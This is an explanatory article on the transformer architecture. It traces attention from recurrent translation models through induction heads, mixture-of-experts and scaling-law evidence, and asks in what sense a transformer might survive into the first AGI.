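# The transformer as a sequence model, and whether it will be part of AGI

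## Sequence models, transformers and what it would mean to survive into AGI

A transformer is a neural network for processing sequences, such as the words of a sentence. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 for machine translation, and it is now the design behind nearly all large language models, the systems that run chatbots and coding agents. Several companies that build these models say their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Whether the first AGI will be a transformer or contain one is an open question, and people who argue about it often mean different things by "transformer", "AGI" and "will be".

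### Tokens, prediction and loss

A sequence model reads an ordered series of units called tokens and predicts missing or later ones. In text, a token is usually a word or a piece of a word; elsewhere it may be a patch of an image or an action. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, might turn "The keys to the cabinet are missing." into eight tokens, one for each of the seven words and one for the full stop. It would break a rare word into several pieces. The network then represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The first transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German and, in its standard version, 512 numbers per token.

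Most language models learn by next-token prediction. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose it gives 60% to "are" and 20% to "is", and the true next token is "are". The loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true token, here −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. If the model had given "are" only 1%, the loss would have been about 4.6. Training repeats this over a huge amount of text, each time slightly changing the network's parameters, its millions or billions of adjustable numbers, to lower the loss.

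The example is deliberately a little tricky because the word just before the gap, "cabinet", is singular and suggests "is". To get "are", the model needs information from "keys", further back. Sequence architectures differ mainly in how they move information from one position to another.

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic needed to train a model, counted in floating-point operations. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that their larger model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or three and a half days on eight graphics processors (GPUs). OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026).

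In training, the whole sentence is already available, so the model's prediction at every position can be scored against the actual next token, such as "keys" after "The" and "to" after "The keys". In generation, there is no true answer to compare with. The model outputs probabilities, and a program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A bad pick stays in the text and affects later predictions. The parameters normally don't change during generation.

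### Recurrent networks and the attention added to them

Before 2017 the usual sequence model was a recurrent network, which reads tokens one at a time and carries a state of fixed size from each step to the next. In its simplest form the update is

hₜ = σ(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the vector of the current token, hₜ₋₁ is the state so far, W and U are tables of learned parameters, and σ squashes each result into the range from 0 to 1. By the time the network reaches "cabinet", whatever it retains about "keys" has been through three more updates. Over long stretches this goes badly. The training signal has to travel back through the same chain of steps and tends to fade on the way, so the network struggles to learn that a distant word mattered. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which dates from the 1990s, eases the problem with gates: learned values that control how much of a memory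 cell to keep, overwrite or pass on. An LSTM can hold on to "plural subject" until the verb arrives.

Translation needs an output whose length and word order differ from the input's. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, handled this with two LSTMs. The first, the encoder, reads the source sentence. Its final state becomes the starting state of the second, the decoder, which writes the translation word by word. During training, as *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes, the decoder receives the true translation as its input, and the loss passes back through both networks. The system had 384 million parameters and took about ten days to train on eight GPUs. Five such networks together scored 34.8 on an English-to-French test, against 33.3 for a conventional system that pieced translations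 together from a table of phrases. (The scale is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with human translations.)

Everything the decoder knew about the source sentence had to fit into 8,000 numbers, whether the sentence had five words or fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this kind of fixed-length summary was a bottleneck. Their encoder keeps one vector for every source word, built from a forward and a backward reading of the sentence. Before the decoder writes its i-th word, a small network gives each source vector hⱼ a score eᵢⱼ for how well it matches the decoder's current state. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the decoder receives the weighted sum:

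αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ),  cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

This mechanism is called attention. When translating the example into French, the model might reach the verb "sont" and put a weight of 0.6 on "are", 0.3 on "keys" and very little on "cabinet". It learns to assign these weights in the same training as everything else, without anyone labelling them by hand.

Bahdanau and colleagues trained translation models with and without attention on the same data. With training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the translation score from 17.82 to 26.75. An attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words still beat the plain model trained on the longer ones. The plain model's quality fell steeply as sentences got longer, while the attention model trained on sentences of up to 50 words held steady even at 50 words and beyond. One long test sentence concerned a doctor's right to admit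 patients, "based on his status as a health care worker". The plain model translated the beginning well, then departed from the meaning and ended with a phrase about someone's state of health.

This is good evidence for the bottleneck, though it is less clean than it looks. Sutskever and colleagues' LSTMs also coped with long sentences, without attention, and the best single network scored 30.6 on the same test, above the 28.45 of Bahdanau and colleagues' longest-trained model. These LSTMs had a larger state than the 1,000-unit plain model in the attention experiment, and they were fed the source sentence backwards. A fixed-size state can work well if it is big enough and the training suits it, which is one reason researchers have returned to the idea.

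These systems added attention to a recurrent network, which still had to step through the sentence in order. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and also did without convolution, the sliding filters that some rival systems used, so that information passed between positions only through attention. They kept the encoder and decoder, the softmax-weighted sum and the generation of one token at a time. Without recurrence to track word order, they had to add a signal to each token's vector to mark its position. The network could now pass information from "keys" to "are" in a single step, and in training it could process all positions of a sentence at once. Most later language models kept only a decoder.

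### What counts as AGI

The plain definition of AGI, a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, is close to the one given by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR also warns that definitions vary. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which requires autonomy and bases the standard partly on the labor market. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead uses a well-educated adult as the standard and adapts the test batteries that psychologists use on people, with 100% as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites these scores and the main weakness, long-term memory.

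The choice matters because current systems' abilities are very uneven. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychological standard requires parity across the whole profile of abilities, so a system with no lasting memory might do a great deal of paid work and still fail it.

When OpenAI launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, doubted it in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, and expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose reasoning benchmark Brockman had just called saturated, said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant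 marketing term". If Brockman is right, some architecture has already reached AGI, and only OpenAI can check which one.

### What belongs to the architecture and what does not

"Transformer" is the name of an architecture, meaning the layout of the network and the operations applied to its vectors. Much of what people say about transformers is about something other than the architecture.

Some limits attributed to transformers come from how developers train and run them rather than from the architecture. Transformers usually write from left to right, but they don't have to. Google DeepMind built DiffusionGemma on the architecture of one of its Gemma 4 models, and it produces text by diffusion, refining a whole block of tokens in parallel. The blocks are 256 tokens long and attention runs in both directions, according to NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT*. Training can also go beyond imitating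 existing text. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that succeed at a task, and OpenAI uses it to teach its models to reason before they answer, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Other limits come from the training data. Astra's knowledge stops at April 30, 2026, and if it can't answer a question about something that happened that May, changing the architecture would not help.

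In their 2014 translation experiments, Sutskever and colleagues raised scores in two ways without changing the network's design. Reversing the word order of the source sentences, a change to the data, raised a single network's score from about 26 to 30.6, about half the gain that attention produced for Bahdanau and colleagues. Having the surrounding program keep twelve candidate translations during generation instead of one raised the five-network system's score from 33.0 to 34.8. Anyone who compares two architectures without holding everything else fixed can easily credit the wrong cause.

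### Three senses of survival

The transformer survives in the strict sense if the first AGI moves information between tokens mainly by softmax attention, the original operation, in which each token takes a weighted average of information from other tokens. It survives in the broad sense if the first AGI does so mainly by attention of any kind, including linear attention, a family of layers that keep a fixed-size state instead of storing entries for all earlier tokens. It survives as a component if the first AGI has a transformer as one of its parts.

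A hypothetical AGI called Heron relies mostly on a language model with 48 layers, of which 36 use linear attention and 12 use softmax attention. It also has a video network, an ordinary transformer that predicts what a camera would see after a given action, and a search program that compares plans. The transformer survives in Heron in the broad sense and as a component, but not in the strict sense, because three-quarters of the language model's layers don't use softmax attention. If all 48 layers used softmax attention, the transformer would survive in all three senses. If they were all LSTM layers, it would survive only as a component, in the video network. Someone who bet that transformers would lead to AGI and someone who bet that AGI would need a new architecture could both claim that Heron won them the bet.

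The word "mainly" is ambiguous because it could refer to the number of layers or to their importance. Heron's 12 softmax layers might retrieve nearly all the exact details it needs from far back in the text, and without them it might fail at half its tasks. Heron is not a strict survivor if we count layers, but it might be if we judge them by importance. The same problem applies to real systems, since developers already build hybrid models that mix the two kinds of layer.

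### How little the leading companies publish

Classifying a real system this way requires knowing what its layers are, and outsiders mostly don't know this for the most capable models. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, December 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned no points on the indicators about the model itself, which include its size and architecture.

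The index looked at models that are now old, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, but the documents for newer ones disclose little more. OpenAI's account of how it trained Astra covers data and reinforcement learning but not size or architecture. Its developer documentation, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists what a customer needs: a context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once) of 1,050,000 tokens, text and image input, and text output. The T in GPT stands for "transformer", but OpenAI chose that name in 2018, so it is weak evidence about the layers of a model from 2026.

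Anthropic received some points for model information, but the training section of its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers data and post-training, not architecture. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count and architecture of the earlier Fable 5 as undisclosed. Google sometimes describes a model's architecture briefly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes its video-generating model as "a transformer-based model" and cites the 2017 paper. The same label could apply to a hybrid like Heron's language model.

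Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and inspect its layers. For example, Google DeepMind reports that one Gemma 4 model has 30 layers and 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for any one token. Firm statements about how current language models are built therefore rest mostly on open-weight models, and applying those statements to Astra or Claude requires guessing how similar the closed models are.

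## How attention passes information between tokens

A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. The simplest version is the decoder-only design, which most language models use. Suppose such a model is given "The keys to the cabinet" and has to predict the next token.

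### Queries, keys and values

The first step, embedding, is a table lookup. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row of learned numbers, and "keys" gets the same row in every sentence, whether it means door keys or piano keys. At this point the vector for "cabinet" contains no information about the words around it.

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares one token's query with the keys of other tokens, and the better a key matches, the more of its token's value the layer passes to the token with the query. Training might, for instance, give the word "cabinet" a query that matches the keys of plural subjects, and give the word "keys" a value that encodes that it is plural.

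Bahdanau and colleagues had used a small network to score each match. Vaswani and colleagues used the dot product instead, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is much faster in practice because a GPU can compute all the scores in one matrix multiplication. The whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q is a table with each token's query in its own row, and K and V hold the keys and values in the same way. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so the entry of QKᵀ in row i and column j is the dot product of token i's query with token j's key. The number d is the length of each query and key. Softmax works on each row of scores separately, and multiplying by V gives each token its weighted sum of values.

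In a small example with d = 2, one token has the query (1, 0) and can attend to three tokens whose values are single numbers.

| Key | Value | Dot product with (1, 0) | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 10 | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.58 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.28 |

Each weight is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all three exponentials, 7.14. The output is 0.58 × 10 + 0.14 × 0 + 0.28 × 5, or about 7.2.

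The output is a blend in which even the token with a score of zero gets 14% of the weight. To copy one value almost exactly, the model needs scores that are far apart. If the first key were (10, 0), for example, the first token would get more than 99% of the weight and the output would be very nearly 10.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores fairly close together before training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. The 2017 model used d = 64, so without the division a typical score would have a magnitude of around 8, and softmax would often give one token nearly all the weight. When that happens, a small change to the parameters hardly changes the attention weights, so training gets almost no signal. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled dot products did badly with long vectors. Dividing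 by 8 brings the magnitude of a typical score down to about 1.

### Several heads and the rest of the layer

The prediction at "cabinet" may depend both on the subject being plural and on a phrase about location having just ended. A single weighted average would blur these two pieces of information, so each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices. The standard 2017 model had eight heads per layer, each producing 64 numbers for every token. The layer joins these into one vector of 512 numbers and multiplies it by another learned matrix, which mixes the heads' results. Because each head works with short vectors, eight heads take about as much computation as one full-width head.

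Next comes the feed-forward network:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here x is one token's vector, and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned. The network expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and reduces the result back to 512. It processes each token separately, using the same parameters at every position. It has about 2.1 million parameters, compared with 1.05 million in the layer's attention matrices.

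Both steps add their result to the vector that went in instead of replacing it. This is the residual connection. In the 2017 design, layer normalization then rescales the sum so that its entries have a standard average and spread:

output = LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x))

"Sublayer" stands for either attention or the feed-forward network. Because of the addition, the vector at "cabinet" can still represent the word itself after picking up "plural subject" from elsewhere. The addition also gives the training signal a direct path back through the stack. *Machine Learning* (2025) compares the addition with the gates of an LSTM, which keep the signal from fading over many time steps.

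After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "cabinet" by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Ideally, "are" gets the highest probability. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many computations can build on one another before the model outputs a token.

### The causal mask and word order

In training, the model predicts every next token of a sentence at once, so the correct answer to each prediction sits one position to the right. Without a mask, "cabinet" could draw on "are", the word it is supposed to predict. The causal mask prevents this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity before softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get no weight. If the three keys in the table belong to the first, second and third tokens of a text, and the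 query belongs to the second, the mask removes the third key, the other two weights become 0.80 and 0.20, and the output rises from 7.2 to 8.0.

The formula also ignores word order. If the rows of the table change places, the weights move with their values and the output is still 7.2. A layer without a mask would therefore treat "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as the same collection of words. With a mask, the first token can draw only on itself, the second only on itself and the first, and so on. This provides weak information about order, but most models need more.

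Vaswani and colleagues added a position encoding to each embedding, a vector of sines and cosines computed from the token's position:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/512)),  PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

Here pos is the position and i numbers the pairs of entries. The first pair repeats about every six tokens, and the slowest takes almost 63,000 tokens to repeat. For a given k, the encoding of the position k steps ahead is the same linear function of the current encoding at every position. "Attention Is All You Need" suggests that this could make it easy for the model to learn rules such as "look two words back". The paper also reports that a learned vector for each position worked about equally well.

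Most current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position and leaves the embeddings unchanged. For example, the query (1, 0) and the key (2, 0) have a dot product of 2 before rotation. If each position adds 30 degrees and the key is two positions before the query, the angle between them becomes 60 degrees and the dot product falls to 1. The result is the same for positions 5 and 3 as for 105 and 103, so the score depends on the content of the tokens and the distance between them, but not on where they occur in the text. Real models split each query and key into many pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by a different angle per position.

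### The KV cache

Because the causal mask prevents each token from drawing on later ones, adding a word to the end of a text doesn't change the vectors before it. The keys and values for the tokens in "The keys to the cabinet" are final once the model has computed them, so the program that runs the model can store them in a KV cache and reuse them during generation.

The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. Once it has produced "are", each layer computes a query, a key and a value for that token and appends the key and value to the cache. It then compares the new query with six keys, the five cached earlier and the token's own, and takes the weighted sum of the six values. The model doesn't store old queries because it never uses them again. Without the cache, it would have to reprocess the entire text for every new token.

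In the standard 2017 decoder, the cache would hold 6,144 numbers per token: a key and a value of 64 numbers each, for eight heads in six layers. The LSTM translator of Sutskever and colleagues used 8,000 numbers to represent the whole source sentence. The cache keeps growing with the text, so long contexts take a lot of memory.

*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how much of the past can influence such a memory from whether a particular past item can still be retrieved separately. A recurrent network's state may carry some influence from every earlier token, but those influences are mixed together. A KV cache keeps a separate entry for each token, and attention uses the query to select among them by content. The same learned matrices can therefore find the word "keys" whether it is three tokens back or three thousand. They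 can also find a surname or variable name that never appeared in the training data, as long as its surroundings give it a key that matches the query.

### Induction heads

Content-based lookup lets a transformer pick up a pattern from its input without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. The best-understood example is simple copying. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) continues with "Sally". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how the model does this.

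The basic mechanism takes two heads in different layers. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it, so the vector at "Sally" also records that "Aunt" came just before. In a later layer, an induction head's query at the second "Aunt" matches the keys of tokens preceded by "Aunt". The head gives most of its weight to "Sally", copies that token's value and raises the probability of "Sally" as the next token. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one ordinary layer is not enough because "Sally" and the second "Aunt" start with no information in common for a query and key to match on.

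Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by a test on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head puts its attention weight on the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and its output makes the model more likely to predict that token next. Memorized phrases can't help on random text, so a head that passes must apply a general rule.

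"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large transformers. It measures in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, which shows how much the extra context helps. In models with at least two layers, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed no such jump and formed no induction heads.

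The matching timelines could have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models. They changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the token before it, a step that otherwise requires a previous-token head. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models, and it appeared earlier in training in deeper ones. They also removed individual heads from trained models, a technique called ablation. In small models with attention but no feed-forward networks, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

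For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports only correlations, from as few as 15 snapshots of training, and no ablations. The paper also notes that the jump in in-context learning may mark the moment when a model learns to combine layers at all. Induction heads would then be one of several results of that change.

### What later experiments confirmed and revised

Later work has confirmed that the heads are common. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small open models, and in each one the best head scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on the repeated-token test, where chance is about 0.01. Removing that one head clearly hurt copying in some models but had little effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the feed-forward network in the same layer hurt copying at least as much, so copying doesn't depend on attention heads alone.

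The claim about most in-context learning has held up less well, largely because "in-context learning" refers to two abilities. One, which Olsson and colleagues measured, is predicting later parts of a text better than earlier parts. The other is few-shot learning, in which a model infers a task from a few examples. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt because the word doesn't appear there.

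*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) seems to extend the original claim to few-shot tasks. Ablating a small share of the induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B cut performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32%, to a level close to random guessing. On language tasks, ablation removed almost all the benefit of including examples in the prompt.

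Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found a confound in that some heads score highly as both induction heads and function-vector heads. A function-vector head outputs a compact representation of the task, such as "give the capital". To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples so that they no longer show a consistent task, replace one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measure how much the probability of the right answer recovers.

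Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads and function-vector heads separately in 12 models, each time sparing the strongest heads of the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads lowered it severely. On the loss measure of Olsson and colleagues, ablating induction heads had the larger effect in all but the smaller models, though the gap narrowed with size. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same split in three models built on a 3-billion-parameter design, in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*.

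Induction might still be a necessary stage in developing few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads during training, but saw no induction heads begin as function-vector heads. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the idea by training a 1-billion-parameter model without rewarding it for copying. Whenever a pair of adjacent tokens repeated an earlier pair in the text, they left the second token of the repeat out of the loss, which excluded 31.7% of the training tokens.

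The model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary one at continuing repeated random sequences. On 34 few-shot tasks that call for more than copying, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. It did better than the ordinary model when the examples never contained the correct answer, scoring 22.1% against 15.1%. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens copied normally.

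This is strong evidence that few-shot learning does not need the sudden rise of induction heads. It is weaker evidence that few-shot learning needs no induction at all, because the altered model still developed some induction heads, though they were fewer and weaker. The scores are also low, and the main results come from one training run of each kind, although a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave results in the same direction.

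In 2022, Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads in large models could match tokens that are merely similar. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) supported this by finding such heads in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, while heads in early layers often copied literally. In a rhyming poem, one middle-layer head at "gleam" attended mainly to the line break after "dream", because the two words share a vowel sound. Other heads matched words across languages or matched "aunt" with "uncle". After finding a match, the rhyme head copied from that position exactly as a literal induction head would.

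The two-head account oversimplifies even the "Aunt Sally" example. Kamath and colleagues found that the heads at the second "Aunt" responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When they suppressed the aunt-or-uncle signal at "Sally" in the matching step, the model stopped copying and predicted generic aunt names. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the heads to get this effect, probably because other heads compensate when a few stop working. A head can also have several unrelated functions. Luger and colleagues describe one that links the two halves of a year such as 1776, the pieces of long words, and successive line breaks. A head that tests positive for induction may therefore do other things too.

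### What has changed since 2017

Raschka (2025), in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, notes that the open models of 2024 and 2025 are still similar in structure to GPT-2, from 2019. But developers have changed most of the parts around attention. Rotary encoding has replaced the sines and cosines. Most models have replaced layer normalization with RMSNorm, which only divides a vector by its typical size and has fewer parameters. They also usually normalize each step's input rather than the sum after it, which makes early training more stable. Practice varies, though, and Gemma 3 normalizes both before and after each step.

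In the feed-forward network, a function called SwiGLU has largely replaced the rule that sets negative numbers to zero. SwiGLU computes two versions of the expanded vector and uses one to scale each number in the other.

A bigger change is the mixture of experts, which replaces a layer's single feed-forward network with many, called experts. A small learned router picks a few of them for each token, so a model can have a huge number of parameters and use only a fraction at a time. DeepSeek V3 has 256 experts in most of its layers. Each token passes through eight that the router selects and one that is always on, so it uses 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues list 11 leading open-weight models as of September 2026, and ten of them use only some of their parameters for each token. The largest, Kimi K3, uses 104 billion out of 2.8 trillion.

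Current models keep the embedding table, the residual connections and the alternation of attention with feed-forward networks. They also keep the attention formula, with its queries, keys, values and √d, although groups of heads now often share keys and values to save memory. Few leading models still apply the formula to the full context in every layer. Of the 11 models that Tan and colleagues list, only K2-Horizon does. The other ten restrict or compress the context available to some layers, or replace some attention layers with recurrent ones.

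## Why transformers overtook recurrent networks

Transformers have two structural advantages over recurrent networks. They process all positions of a text at once during training, which makes good use of a GPU. Any two tokens are also one step apart within a layer, which makes it easier to learn that a distant word matters.

### Parallel training and short paths

An LSTM layer processing a text of 1,000 tokens has to make 1,000 updates one after another, however many processors are free, because each state depends on the previous one. A transformer layer computes all 1,000 queries, keys and values in three matrix multiplications and all the attention scores in one more. The layers still run in order, but the 2017 decoder has only six, and a longer text doesn't add any.

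A transformer loses this advantage when it generates text, because it too has to produce its 1,000 tokens one at a time. Even in training, a developer can keep a GPU fairly busy with an LSTM by processing many texts at once, although memory limits how many long texts fit, as Vaswani and colleagues point out.

Suppose a name appears at token 10 and matters again at token 1,000. In an LSTM, information about the name passes through 990 updates to reach token 1,000, and the training signal passes back through the same updates. An attention layer compares the query at token 1,000 directly with the key at token 10. Convolution falls in between. If each filter reads three positions, spaced further apart in each successive layer, connecting the two tokens takes about seven layers.

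Attention needs less arithmetic than recurrence for short sequences, but more for long ones. For n tokens and vectors of length d, an attention layer takes roughly n²d operations and a recurrent layer roughly nd². With d = 512, a 50-token sentence takes about 1.3 million operations with attention and 13 million with recurrence. At 1,000 tokens, attention takes 512 million and recurrence 262 million. Attention then needs about twice as many operations, but nearly all of them can run in parallel.

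### The 2017 translation results

Vaswani and colleagues compared the transformer with the best translation systems of the day. Google's GNMT and a mixture-of-experts system were built on LSTMs, while ConvS2S used convolutions. All three already had attention, so the comparison tests the effect of removing recurrence or convolution, not of adding attention.

| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Compute, English–German | Compute, English–French |
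|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, several networks combined | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, standard | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

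The standard model trained for 12 hours on eight NVIDIA P100 GPUs and beat every earlier system on English–German, but scored below all of them on English–French. The large model beat them all on both language pairs. On English–German, it used as much compute as GNMT and scored 3.8 points higher. On English–French, it used about a sixth of GNMT's compute and a fiftieth of that of the combined ConvS2S networks.

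The table compares whole systems, so some of the gain may come from Vaswani and colleagues' choice of learning-rate schedule and regularization (techniques that keep a model from memorizing its training data). They estimated compute by multiplying training time by the speed of the chips, so a design that left a GPU idle would get a high estimate even if it needed little arithmetic.

### Scaling laws and the LSTM comparison of 2020

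A good translation score doesn't show that a design will keep improving as it gets bigger. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on web text and found that the loss fell along smooth curves:

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076,  L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings, C is the training compute, and N₀ and C₀ are fitted constants. Each formula applies when nothing else, such as a shortage of data, limits the model. Researchers call such relationships scaling laws. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%. Ten times more compute lowers it by about 11%, and halving it would take about a million times more compute. The returns diminish steeply, but a developer can predict them before paying for a large training run.

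Kaplan and colleagues also found that a transformer's shape hardly matters. They varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, and the loss changed by only a few percent. This result doesn't extend to the choice between architectures, because all of these models were transformers.

The result was different for LSTMs. Kaplan and colleagues trained some on the same data, with the same 1,024-token context, and compared them with transformers of equal parameter count. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens early in the context but worse on later ones. This fits the path-length argument, since distance matters more later in the context. But the comparison is by parameter count, so it doesn't show which design gives the lower loss for the same compute or training time. It also covers only the LSTMs of 2020, not their successors.

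### How much progress came from the change of architecture

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to estimate how much individual inventions had contributed to more efficient training. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that reaching the same performance took 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012. Such improvements are measured in compute-equivalent gain, which is 10 for a method that needs a tenth of the old one's compute to reach the same loss.

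Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer and undid one improvement at a time, such as the activation function, the position encoding or the normalization. Most of these improvements gave less than a twofold gain. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the move from an LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

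That was nowhere near 22,000, so they asked whether some gains grow with scale. They trained three families of models: LSTMs, modern transformers, and "retro" transformers with most of the later improvements removed. The largest had 29 million parameters. To each family they fitted the curve

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

where 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformer curves are almost parallel, so the later improvements are worth about the same at any scale. The LSTM's curve is flatter.

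To match the loss of a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies the ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute by about 2.4. In the experiments, this ratio grew from about 8 to 29 as the target loss fell. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a ratio of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017.

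They then extend the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for 2023, and get a total gain of 3,360. Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer contributes a factor of 352, and dividing compute better between model size and data contributes a factor of 3.7. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most extra compute into larger models, but a 2022 DeepMind study, known as Chinchilla, found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. All the other improvements together contribute a factor of about 2.6.

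Gundlach and colleagues compare the logarithms of these gains because the gains multiply. The logarithm of 352 is 72% of the logarithm of 3,360, so they attribute 72% of the total gain to the move from LSTMs to transformers. That share grows with scale because the gap between the two designs keeps widening while most other gains stay fixed.

Most of that factor of 352 appeared only because developers kept spending more on compute, so the 72% can't be credited to the architecture alone. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which developers keep training the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer on ever larger budgets. Efficiency seems to improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't improve at all when measured against transformers without experts, because the advantage over them stays at a factor of 2.

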